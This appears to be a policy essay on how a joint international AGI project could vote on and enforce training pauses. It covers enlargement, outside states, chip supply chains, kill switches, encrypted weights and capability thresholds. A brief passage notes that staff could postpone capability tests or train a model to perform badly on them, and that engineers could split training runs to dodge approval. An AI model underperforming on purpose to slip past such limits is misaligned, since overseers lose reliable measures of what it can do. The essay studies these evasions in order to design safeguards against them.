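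Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, counted the laws that the EU adopted between 1994 and 2014, timed the proposals made between 1994 and 2012, and found no gridlock after ten countries joined in 2004. The number of Council regulations had fallen by about a third before the new members arrived, then held steady. Directives, which member states must write into national law, fell from 276 in the five years before enlargement to 220 in the five years after. But more than 60% of the directives proposed after enlargement became law within two years, compared with just under half of the earlier ones.

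The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Hertz and Leuffen try to isolate the effect of size over a thirty-year period that includes several enlargements but less than three years after 2004. Toshkov compares the periods before and after a single enlargement, and the Union also changed its procedures over that time. For example, the European Parliament and the Council reached early agreements on more laws, which probably accounts for some of the extra speed. Other things being equal, additional members may well slow decisions, but an organisation may make up the lost time by improving its procedures. Toshkov admits that it is extremely hard to separate the effect of enlargement from everything else that changed.

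The newcomers' opinions mattered too. Toshkov finds that they voted together against fairly united older members in only a few fields, such as asylum and climate change, and otherwise split along the lines that already divided the Council. This is the absorption Tsebelis describes, in which new members change little if their views lie within the existing range. But both studies could miss some of the damage, because the Commission may not propose laws it expects governments to reject.

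In *Wider and deeper?*, Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014) use the EU's institutions to explain how enlargement and integration affect each other. Gilligan offers a possible example. As its members became more varied, the EU moved away from identical rules in some fields and had states recognise one another's standards instead, which let it keep integrating.

Such adjustments aren't automatic. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute, expects further enlargement to increase the pressure to give up unanimity, but thinks reform depends on large states making attractive offers to small ones, without which the EU may grow but not integrate further. Governments also prefer to compromise even when they could outvote one another. The Centre for European Reform reports that the Council took more than 80% of its decisions between 2010 and 2024 without a vote against, though the share fell below 75%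 in the last two years.

The EU passes hundreds of laws, so member governments can trade concessions across them or let a difficult one wait a year. A joint AGI project would find it harder to do either, because a decision to stop a dangerous training run might come up only once and need an answer within days.

### How outsiders could undo a pause

A state outside the pause could rent its data centres to companies whose own governments had stopped them from training, and a member government that wanted to cheat could move its research there too. An outsider that made chips or chipmaking equipment could sell to anyone still building. Outside states could also offer money and visas to researchers who wanted to carry on. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose draft treaty to halt superintelligence was described earlier, argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful could greatly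 help an outside project.

Some of the damage would take longer to appear. Outsiders could keep improving hardware and algorithms, so a dangerous model would need a smaller cluster each year. Members would have to pay to monitor them. The members' own companies would face competitors with no safety costs, and might lobby their governments to leave the coalition. The team expects the cost of monitoring to put off small countries most, because they have smaller economies and less intelligence capacity.

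A pause that doesn't cover everyone could be worse than no pause. The MIRI team points out that if only some developers adopt a pause, the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones continue, so the lead may pass to whoever worries least about safety.

### Which outsiders matter

Most states could do little of this today. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, cite a count of 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. They also report that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

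Counting data centres is a crude way to measure AI capacity, because a small server hall counts the same as a giant training site. China ranks below Germany on this measure, even though it has far more AI computing power than the entire EU. The investment figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China.

Cai and Guan group India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates together as developing countries that pursue autonomy in both technology and regulation. They put most African Union members in a different group, which directs AI towards development goals. This is a problem for a coalition that wants to pause, because the developing countries best able to host a frontier project are also among the least likely to accept limits set by others.

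Chip supply is much more concentrated. According to the MIRI team, American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need.

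| State | What it has | What it could do outside a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Production of almost all advanced AI chips | Supply anyone still training |
| Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines | Equip a rival chip industry |
| South Korea | Two of the three main makers of fast memory | Supply a rival chip industry |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Energy, capital and ambitious plans for data centres | Host training for foreign companies |
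| India | Many engineers and a large market, but only about 18,000 chips in its public pool | Shelter developers now, and host training later |
| Most African and island states | Few data centres | Little, unless training becomes much cheaper |

A coalition that wanted to control the supply of new chips would need the first three more than it needed a hundred other states. Taiwan would be hard to include in any project that included China, which doesn't accept that Taiwan is a state. The Emirates' importance depends on who controls the machines there. If an American company owns them and the United States joins the pause, the Emirates can't simply keep using them for training.

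The count of most-cited researchers by Abecassis and colleagues shows that talent is spread more widely than chips. Researchers without a large cluster can't train a frontier model, but they can make training more efficient, and a state that shelters them needs little equipment of its own.

### Inviting outsiders early or forcing them to comply

Before Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the blog of GovAI, a research centre. The post compares leaving countries out with inviting them early. Adan accepts that small, similar groups reach consensus faster, and that most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies. Rules made by a small group can also spread later. The rich countries' plan for a global minimum tax began in two exclusive forums, the OECD and the G20, and more than 130 countries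 eventually took part. But the comparison may not hold for AI, because the countries that joined the tax plan late did no irreversible harm in the meantime.

Adan thinks policymakers underrate the arguments for including developing countries from the start. AI capabilities spread, so rules that work with five countries today may need fifty later. Countries that helped to write the rules are more likely to keep to them, and early drafts may put later members off, for example by treating the spread of technology mainly as a threat. For some dangers, a failure in one country is enough to endanger the rest. A biological design tool published in a single country would be available everywhere, and building one takes so little computing power that controls on large clusters would miss it.

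Adan cites two failed agreements as warnings, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries negotiated largely among themselves. They are imperfect examples because opposition within rich countries also helped to defeat them. France's withdrawal helped to end the first in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the second in 2012. Adan's warning about rival coalitions has held up better. China had already announced an AI study group within BRICS, and it has since launched its own body for AI cooperation, though it might have done this regardless of whom the West invited.

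Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes a similar case against an essay Amodei published in June 2026, which proposed that democracies coordinate regulation and share chips among themselves. Ryan argues that any serious system needs verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group will struggle to achieve either. Inspectors have to go where the danger is, including rivals' territory, and states are more likely to obey rules they helped to shape.

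The argument about verification is mainly a reason to include China, because most countries have nothing yet to inspect. The argument about legitimacy applies to many more states. Ryan's model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose inspection system covers rivals as well as friends. Most of that treaty's members have no say over the great powers' arsenals, which suggests a state can accept common rules and inspections without a vote on every important decision.

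The MIRI team wants almost every state to join its treaty and proposes incentives rather than relying on persuasion. Members would get access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less. Non-members would get no chips or chipmaking equipment from the coalition, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Barrett's simplest model includes no such penalty for staying out, but the Montreal Protocol imposed a similar one by restricting trade with non-members.

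The treaty would also bar members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state could face arrest. If any state, member or not, seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions, go on to cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have twelve months to help neutralise its large clusters and other means of building superintelligence, and would still be subject to the same measures afterwards.

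A small coalition that included both the United States and China could probably keep most outsiders from the frontier for years, because they could not easily replace their chips as they wore out. Without either country, it could do much less. Under the plan, a small coalition would also rely heavily on force to make up for missing members. A government like Pakistan's already fears that pacing will become gatekeeping, and a threat to disable its data centres under a treaty it never signed would confirm that fear. Inviting more states to join early would leave fewer for the coalition to threaten.

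### How much agreement is wider coverage worth?

A founder can combine the two considerations by multiplying the chance that the members agree on a pause by the share of frontier computing power it would cover. Suppose a small coalition has a 60% chance of agreeing on a pause that covers 70%, which gives a score of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A wider coalition with a 50% chance of agreeing on a pause that covers 85% scores 0.425. The wider coalition scores higher if its chance of agreement is above 49.4%, but nobody can estimate such a chance to within a percentage point.

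The gain of fifteen percentage points is also larger than most newcomers could provide. On the 2025 estimate by Abecassis and colleagues, the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing power, so no coalition without it could cover even 30%. Adding China would raise the coverage of an American-led pause to 90%, and then adding the EU would raise it to 95%. All other countries together would add the last 5%. If a coalition that covered 95% had a 60% chance of agreeing on a pause, admitting everyone else would help on this measure only if the chance stayed above 57%. For a state with almost no computing power, even a tiny drop in that chance would outweigh the added coverage. The case for admitting such states therefore depends on their future capacity, their chips or researchers, or the legitimacy they bring.

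The average can be badly misleading because it counts every percentage point of uncovered computing power as equally dangerous. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10% of the world's frontier computing power. If the small coalition leaves 30% uncovered, but that is split among ten countries that have 3% each and don't cooperate, none of them has enough for the run. If the wider coalition leaves only 15% uncovered, but one developer controls all of it, that developer can go ahead. The small coalition's pause would then be safer, even though it covers less computing power.

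The length of a pause also depends on how far behind the best outside developer is. Suppose it is one year behind the small coalition. A pause can then last about a year before the outsider catches up, so a 60% chance of agreeing to pause gives an expected 0.6 years of useful delay. If the wider coalition includes that developer and the next best outsider is three years behind, a 50% chance of agreement gives 1.5 years. But if the wider coalition adds only developers that are further behind, the pause still lasts about a year and the expected delay falls to 0.5 years. Coverage rises from 70% to 85% in both cases, so a founder should first ask whether a candidate is the developer most likely to catch up, or could supply or shelter that developer.

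## Which voting rules would protect a pause in a larger membership?

Founders who admit a state for its chips or researchers can still choose rules that limit how its vote affects a pause. The most detailed set so far is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a plain-English draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought ranks political feasibility first among its aims, then at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, then keeping any single country from controlling superintelligence. It warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. Its rules would make a dangerous model hard to release, but they would leave the decision to pause training largely to the United States.

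### Who could pass or block a decision in "Intelsat for AGI"

The United States would own 52% of the project's shares, and the other eight founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would own 15% between them. Countries "in good standing", which have agreed to stop training their own frontier models, would receive 10%. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

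Votes are allocated according to equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, and major ones need two thirds of the votes. In the main proposal, two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

If every share carried a vote, nothing could pass without the United States, because all the other members together would have only 48%. The United States could take ordinary decisions alone but would need another 14.7% of the votes for a major one. The founders' combined 67% is just over the two thirds needed for a major decision, so they could pass one even if every newcomer objected, but a single dissenting founder could leave them short.

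But many of the shares carry no vote. Companies would get profits without voting rights, and so would countries in good standing that don't join. Unsold shares presumably carry no vote either. So at the start, only the founders would vote, and the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes.

| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | None |
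| Founders, and states that have bought all 23% | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| The same, plus the 10% for countries in good standing | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

Under the treaty's wording, the United States could pass major decisions alone until other states had bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale. The other eight founders have too few votes to stop it without newcomers. This supports the view that wider membership can help a slowdown, as long as some newcomers want one. Even if states bought all 23 points, the eight founders would need slightly more than 15 of the newcomers' 23 votes to block a deployment that the United States wanted. Small states would have little part in such votes, because a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the project's board.

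Forethought's list of major decisions includes deployment, so releasing a finished model requires two thirds of the votes. A pause in training is not on the list, so it would need only a simple majority unless the members added it. The United States has a simple majority in every row of the table, so it could impose or block a pause even if all the other members disagreed.

The treaty offers one other route to a pause. The project must follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a developer needs before it trains or releases a more capable model. Two thirds of the votes must approve the policy, so members with more than a third could block any version that didn't specify when training has to stop. The treaty leaves open what vote is needed to change the policy later, so it's unclear how long that requirement to stop would last.

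Development-first states would find some of the terms fairly generous. Members would need approval for their own training runs only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty from MIRI's team. On the same assumptions as before, India's public pool of chips would take about four and a half years to perform that many operations. A founder that distrusted a candidate would need two thirds of the votes to keep it out, because excluding a state that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision.

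### Kill switches and divided models

The founders could also physically stop the project. In the main proposal, the data centres have kill switches that all the founders' leaders can use. Forethought wants the switches in case the United States takes over the data centres after building AGI, but a switch that works then would also stop a dangerous training run. The project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and give every founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so any four could keep a finished model locked. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands would be enough, and all four signed the Call for Control in September 2026.

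Newcomers would have neither of these safety vetoes. They also couldn't withdraw machines from a training run, because half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. So the number of states able to stop the machines would stay at nine, however many joined.

Nine states may already be too many if one leader can stop a training run alone, and Forethought doesn't settle whether one can. In the earlier model of honest mistakes, where each state has a 16% chance of misjudging a good training run, the chance that at least one of nine would wrongly stop it is 79%. If three leaders had to agree to stop it, the chance of a wrongful stop would fall to 16%.

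The founders can't be certain that either veto would work. A government could disconnect the switches in data centres on its own soil, and the United States would have half of them. Encryption protects a stored model, but the machines probably need the weights in usable form to run it. Founders who had agreed to open a model would therefore struggle to lock it again. The draft treaty includes neither device, so the founders would have to add both.

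Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses of a few months at a time. If the United States alone could call those pauses, the other members would be helping to fund the lead without being able to use it to pause.

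### How the first Intelsat treated newcomers

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired the plan, let new members dilute the founders' votes, within limits. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, which reflected its expected use of the system. When states joined, all the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers as a group could not exceed 17% and the United States could not fall below 50.5%. In the AGI plan, newcomers buy shares the founders have reserved for them, so the United States keeps 52% of the equity and only its share of the votes falls.

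Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones, so they could not pass without some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

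The other founders accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The United States wanted to make the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and promised to renegotiate afterwards. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. The draft AGI treaty similarly promises permanent terms five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But the most important votes on whether to pause would probably come before AGI or soon after it, while the interim rules still applied. A state that joined hoping for a fairer say later might get it when there was little left to decide.

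The United States kept developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations partly because it expected them to ask for one vote per country. This is some evidence about which voting rules the United States will accept, but Intelsat's record is poor evidence about restraint, because its members all wanted the satellites in orbit.

### Six rules applied to the same twenty states

Members could protect a pause in other ways, whether or not they weighted their votes. The table applies six rules to the earlier example of ten founders and ten newcomers with one vote each. Seven founders and four newcomers want a pause in Case A, compared with three founders and four newcomers in Case B. A pause that needs fourteen of the twenty votes fails in both cases.

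| Rule | Case A: 11 of 20 want a pause | Case B: 7 of 20 want a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing needs two thirds | 9 to continue: work stops | 13 to continue: work stops |
| A third of the members can stop work for 60 days, and a simple majority can extend this | Work stops, and 11 votes extend the pause | Work stops for 60 days, then resumes |
| Founders can adopt a capability limit by two thirds before enlargement, and crossing it later needs two thirds of all members | 7 of 10 founders adopt a limit, and 9 of 20 want to cross it: work stops there | 3 of 10 founders want a limit: work continues |
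| Continuing needs a majority of founders and a majority of newcomers | 3 of 10 founders to continue: work stops | 7 of 10 and 6 of 10 to continue: work continues |
| Only founders vote on safety, and a pause needs two thirds | 7 of 10 to pause: work stops | 3 of 10 to pause: work continues |
| States must accept the safety rules to join, four of the six unwilling newcomers refuse, and a pause needs two thirds | 11 of 16 to pause: work stops | 7 of 16 to pause: work continues |

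Every rule protects the pause in Case A. In Case B, where most of the founders want to carry on, work stops only under a rule that requires approval to continue or one that lets a minority impose a short pause. The other four rules help only when the founders are already cautious, so they would do little for a project whose main founder objects to slowing down.

### Approval before work continues

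If continuing requires two thirds of the votes, seven states can stop a training run that thirteen want. Members who thought this excessive could require only a simple majority to continue. Work would then stop in Case A, with nine votes to continue, and go ahead in Case B, with thirteen. This rule would still favour caution slightly, since a tied vote or a postponed meeting would leave training paused.

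Under the two-thirds version, a state in a blocking minority could vote against a run it considers safe, either to hold out for more computing power from the others or to give its national programme time to catch up. Approval rules at least treat every member alike, which should matter to governments that fear gatekeeping. But if the same few rich countries kept voting no, a development-first government would have trouble explaining at home why those countries could deny it a model it had helped pay for.

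Amodei's proposed law would give a similar power to testers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would require a risk assessment every time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let government or licensed testers block both training and release. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier. In a joint project, the testers' refusal could stand unless two thirds of the members overruled it. States would find it harder to trade a tester's verdict for favours than to trade their own votes, though they would probably compete over who appointed the testers.

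The project's engineers could avoid a vote by splitting a large training run into several, each too small to need approval, or by further training a model the members had already approved. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the computing power used to train a model and the earlier versions it was built from, and approvals would have to expire.

### A short pause that a minority can impose

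A temporary pause lets members act on a worry before they can prove it to the rest. In Case B, the three worried founders were one short of the four they needed to make up a third of the original ten. With four of the newcomers, they have seven of twenty, which is just over a third, so enlargement gives this cautious minority a power it didn't have before.

The rule should require a share of the members rather than a fixed number. Suppose each state independently has a 20% chance of wanting a pause. If any four states can impose one, the chance of a pause is 12% among ten members but 59% among twenty. If a pause requires a third of the members, the chance among twenty is 9%.

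A time limit makes the rule easier for the majority to accept, since they regain control after 60 days. Intelsat's members put the same limit on European objections to a launch. But a determined minority could impose a second pause on the day the first one ended, so the project would have to require new evidence each time. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 60-day pause would use up between a sixth and a third of such a lead, and a member that wanted the project to lose its lead could call for a pause when it would do the most damage.

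A couple of months can be enough to improve safety. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei credits the delay with helping the company move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, 2026). But Anthropic chose this delay and had good reason to use it well. Members who had opposed a pause might wait for it to lapse while their engineers prepared data and code to catch up on training afterwards.

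### Limits that apply automatically

Members can also agree in advance to stop work when a model reaches a set level of measured capability. Stopping then doesn't require winning a vote during an emergency, when the model in question may be the most valuable one the project has built. The founders in Case A could adopt such a limit before anyone else joined, and the newcomers would be five votes short of the number needed to cross it.

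OpenAI wants companies to adopt something like this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI has not proposed where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

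Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. Whether that is fair depends on how many votes it takes to raise a limit. Under a simple majority rule, the thirteen states in Case B that want to continue could raise the limit whenever a model came close to it, but under a two-thirds rule they would be one vote short.

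The choice of measure is just as important. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is about as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A joint project that relied on perplexity alone could stay within its limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. Several different tests would be harder to evade, although staff could still postpone a test or train a model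 to do badly on it.

Amodei proposes a waiting period with a simpler trigger. A company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The wait is meant to slow AI's contribution to its own development, which is already large. The Straits Times reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

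The wait would delay AI progress by less than its length suggests. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the most dangerous kind. On that assumption, 60-day waits would add up to 360 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the 60-day rule into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found a delay of about four months, because researchers in the model keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. With a 14-day wait, the delay was 37 days.

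For the same reason, development-first states might accept such a wait fairly easily. It would not interrupt their use of existing models or stop anyone from training. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, so a project that wanted one would need a stronger trigger. But he also proposes capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up.

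In the Call for Control, the President of the Republic of Finland and other leaders suggested a meeting of states, which is the trigger with the widest known support. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A meeting alone would not restrain anyone, but a joint project could stop work at the threshold until its members had met and voted to continue.

Automatic limits also partly answer Pakistan's objection to gatekeeping, because states agree on them before anyone knows which model they will stop. The founders could still abuse these limits by setting them just above what their own companies have built, or by running all the tests themselves. Newcomers would have more reason to trust the results if their own experts could repeat the measurements.

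### Separate majorities for founders and newcomers

Suppose all ten newcomers and four of the ten founders want to continue. They have fourteen of the twenty votes, so the two-thirds approval rule would not stop them. A rule that also requires a majority of the founders would stop them, because only four founders want to continue. Of the six rules, only this one lets newcomers vote on every run but prevents them from outvoting a cautious group of founders, however many newcomers join. Forethought's requirement that six of the nine founders agree to major decisions has the same effect.

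The rule has the opposite effect if it applies to pausing instead of continuing. In Case A, seven of the ten founders want a pause but only four of the ten newcomers do, so the newcomers' group would defeat it. This can give a few states a lot of power. In the Seabed Authority's chambers, for example, two large investors can save a mining plan that almost everyone else opposes. A joint AGI project should be especially wary of a separate chamber for states that host its data centres, since they would lose the most income from a pause.

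A permanent founders' group would also mean that newcomers could never become full members. They would find this easier to accept if their own group had an equal say, and the members of the Montreal Protocol have tightened their rules several times under a similar arrangement. Some states would try to choose their group. The Emirates might ask to vote with the founders once they hosted enough of the project's machines, and founders who wanted to continue the project would have an incentive to let them. Fixing the groups in the treaty would prevent this, but the arrangement would look more outdated every year.

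### Votes on benefits but not on safety

Founders could instead let new members vote on how to share the project's computing power and profits, but not on when to stop. This keeps the pause in Case A as it was before enlargement. But it also removes the protection newcomers might have offered in Case B, where their votes would have left the supporters of a training run one vote short of two thirds.

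Barring newcomers from voting on safety would be particularly unwise with Forethought's weighted votes. The United States, whose government rejects international limits, would permanently keep 78% of the votes on safety questions, enough to pass alone any decision that didn't also need the other founders' agreement. Governments that have asked for mandatory testing, such as Kenya's and South Africa's, would have no say.

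Members would also argue about which decisions concern safety. Withholding a finished model is a safety measure, but it also deprives people of the model's benefits. A founder could cite safety to keep a useful system for itself, and European governments that lost access to Mythos after ten days would be quick to suspect this. Newcomers could retaliate with their votes on other matters, for example by refusing to approve the budget until training resumed, which would give them a veto over pauses that nobody had intended.

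Of the six rules, this one would probably damage the project's legitimacy the most, because development-first states would be bound by safety decisions they had no part in making. Founders could reduce the damage by granting full votes after a fixed period of compliance, say three years. Intelsat's newcomers could expect better terms because the United States had promised in advance to renegotiate. For AI, the waiting period would have to end while there were still important decisions to make.

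### Conditions of entry

If the project requires every newcomer to accept its existing safety rules, all members can have equal votes after they join. This requirement works partly by discouraging the least willing candidates from joining. In Case A, eleven of twenty members want a pause. If three of the six unwilling newcomers refuse the conditions, the supporters have eleven of seventeen votes and need twelve. If a fourth refuses, eleven of sixteen votes is enough.

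However, if one of those four states was the developer most likely to catch up with the project, its absence from the membership would shorten the pause, regardless of how it affected the vote.

A country that accepts a rule in order to join may also oppose it later. Antigua and Barbuda voted for the whaling ban in the week it joined the whaling commission, and now campaigns against the ban. The project would therefore have to make its safety rules both compulsory for new members and hard to repeal, for instance by requiring the votes of two thirds of all members to lift a pause. In Case A, only nine of the twenty members would vote to lift it, so the pause would stay in place. Newcomers might also try to join with a reservation to the safety rules, as Iceland did with the whaling ban when it rejoined the commission, so the treaty would have to forbid such reservations.

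Founders could also misuse the conditions. They might add commercial terms to the safety rules, such as a duty to buy chips from their own companies, or adopt weak rules before enlargement and then insist that newcomers can't strengthen them. The second problem could be fixed fairly easily by letting a simple majority tighten a safety rule while still requiring two-thirds to loosen it. The eleven states that want a pause in Case A could then adopt one even if all the unwilling newcomers took part. The United States would be hard to persuade, since a majority of other states could stop an American training run. Under Forethought's voting weights they could not, because no majority is possible without the United States.
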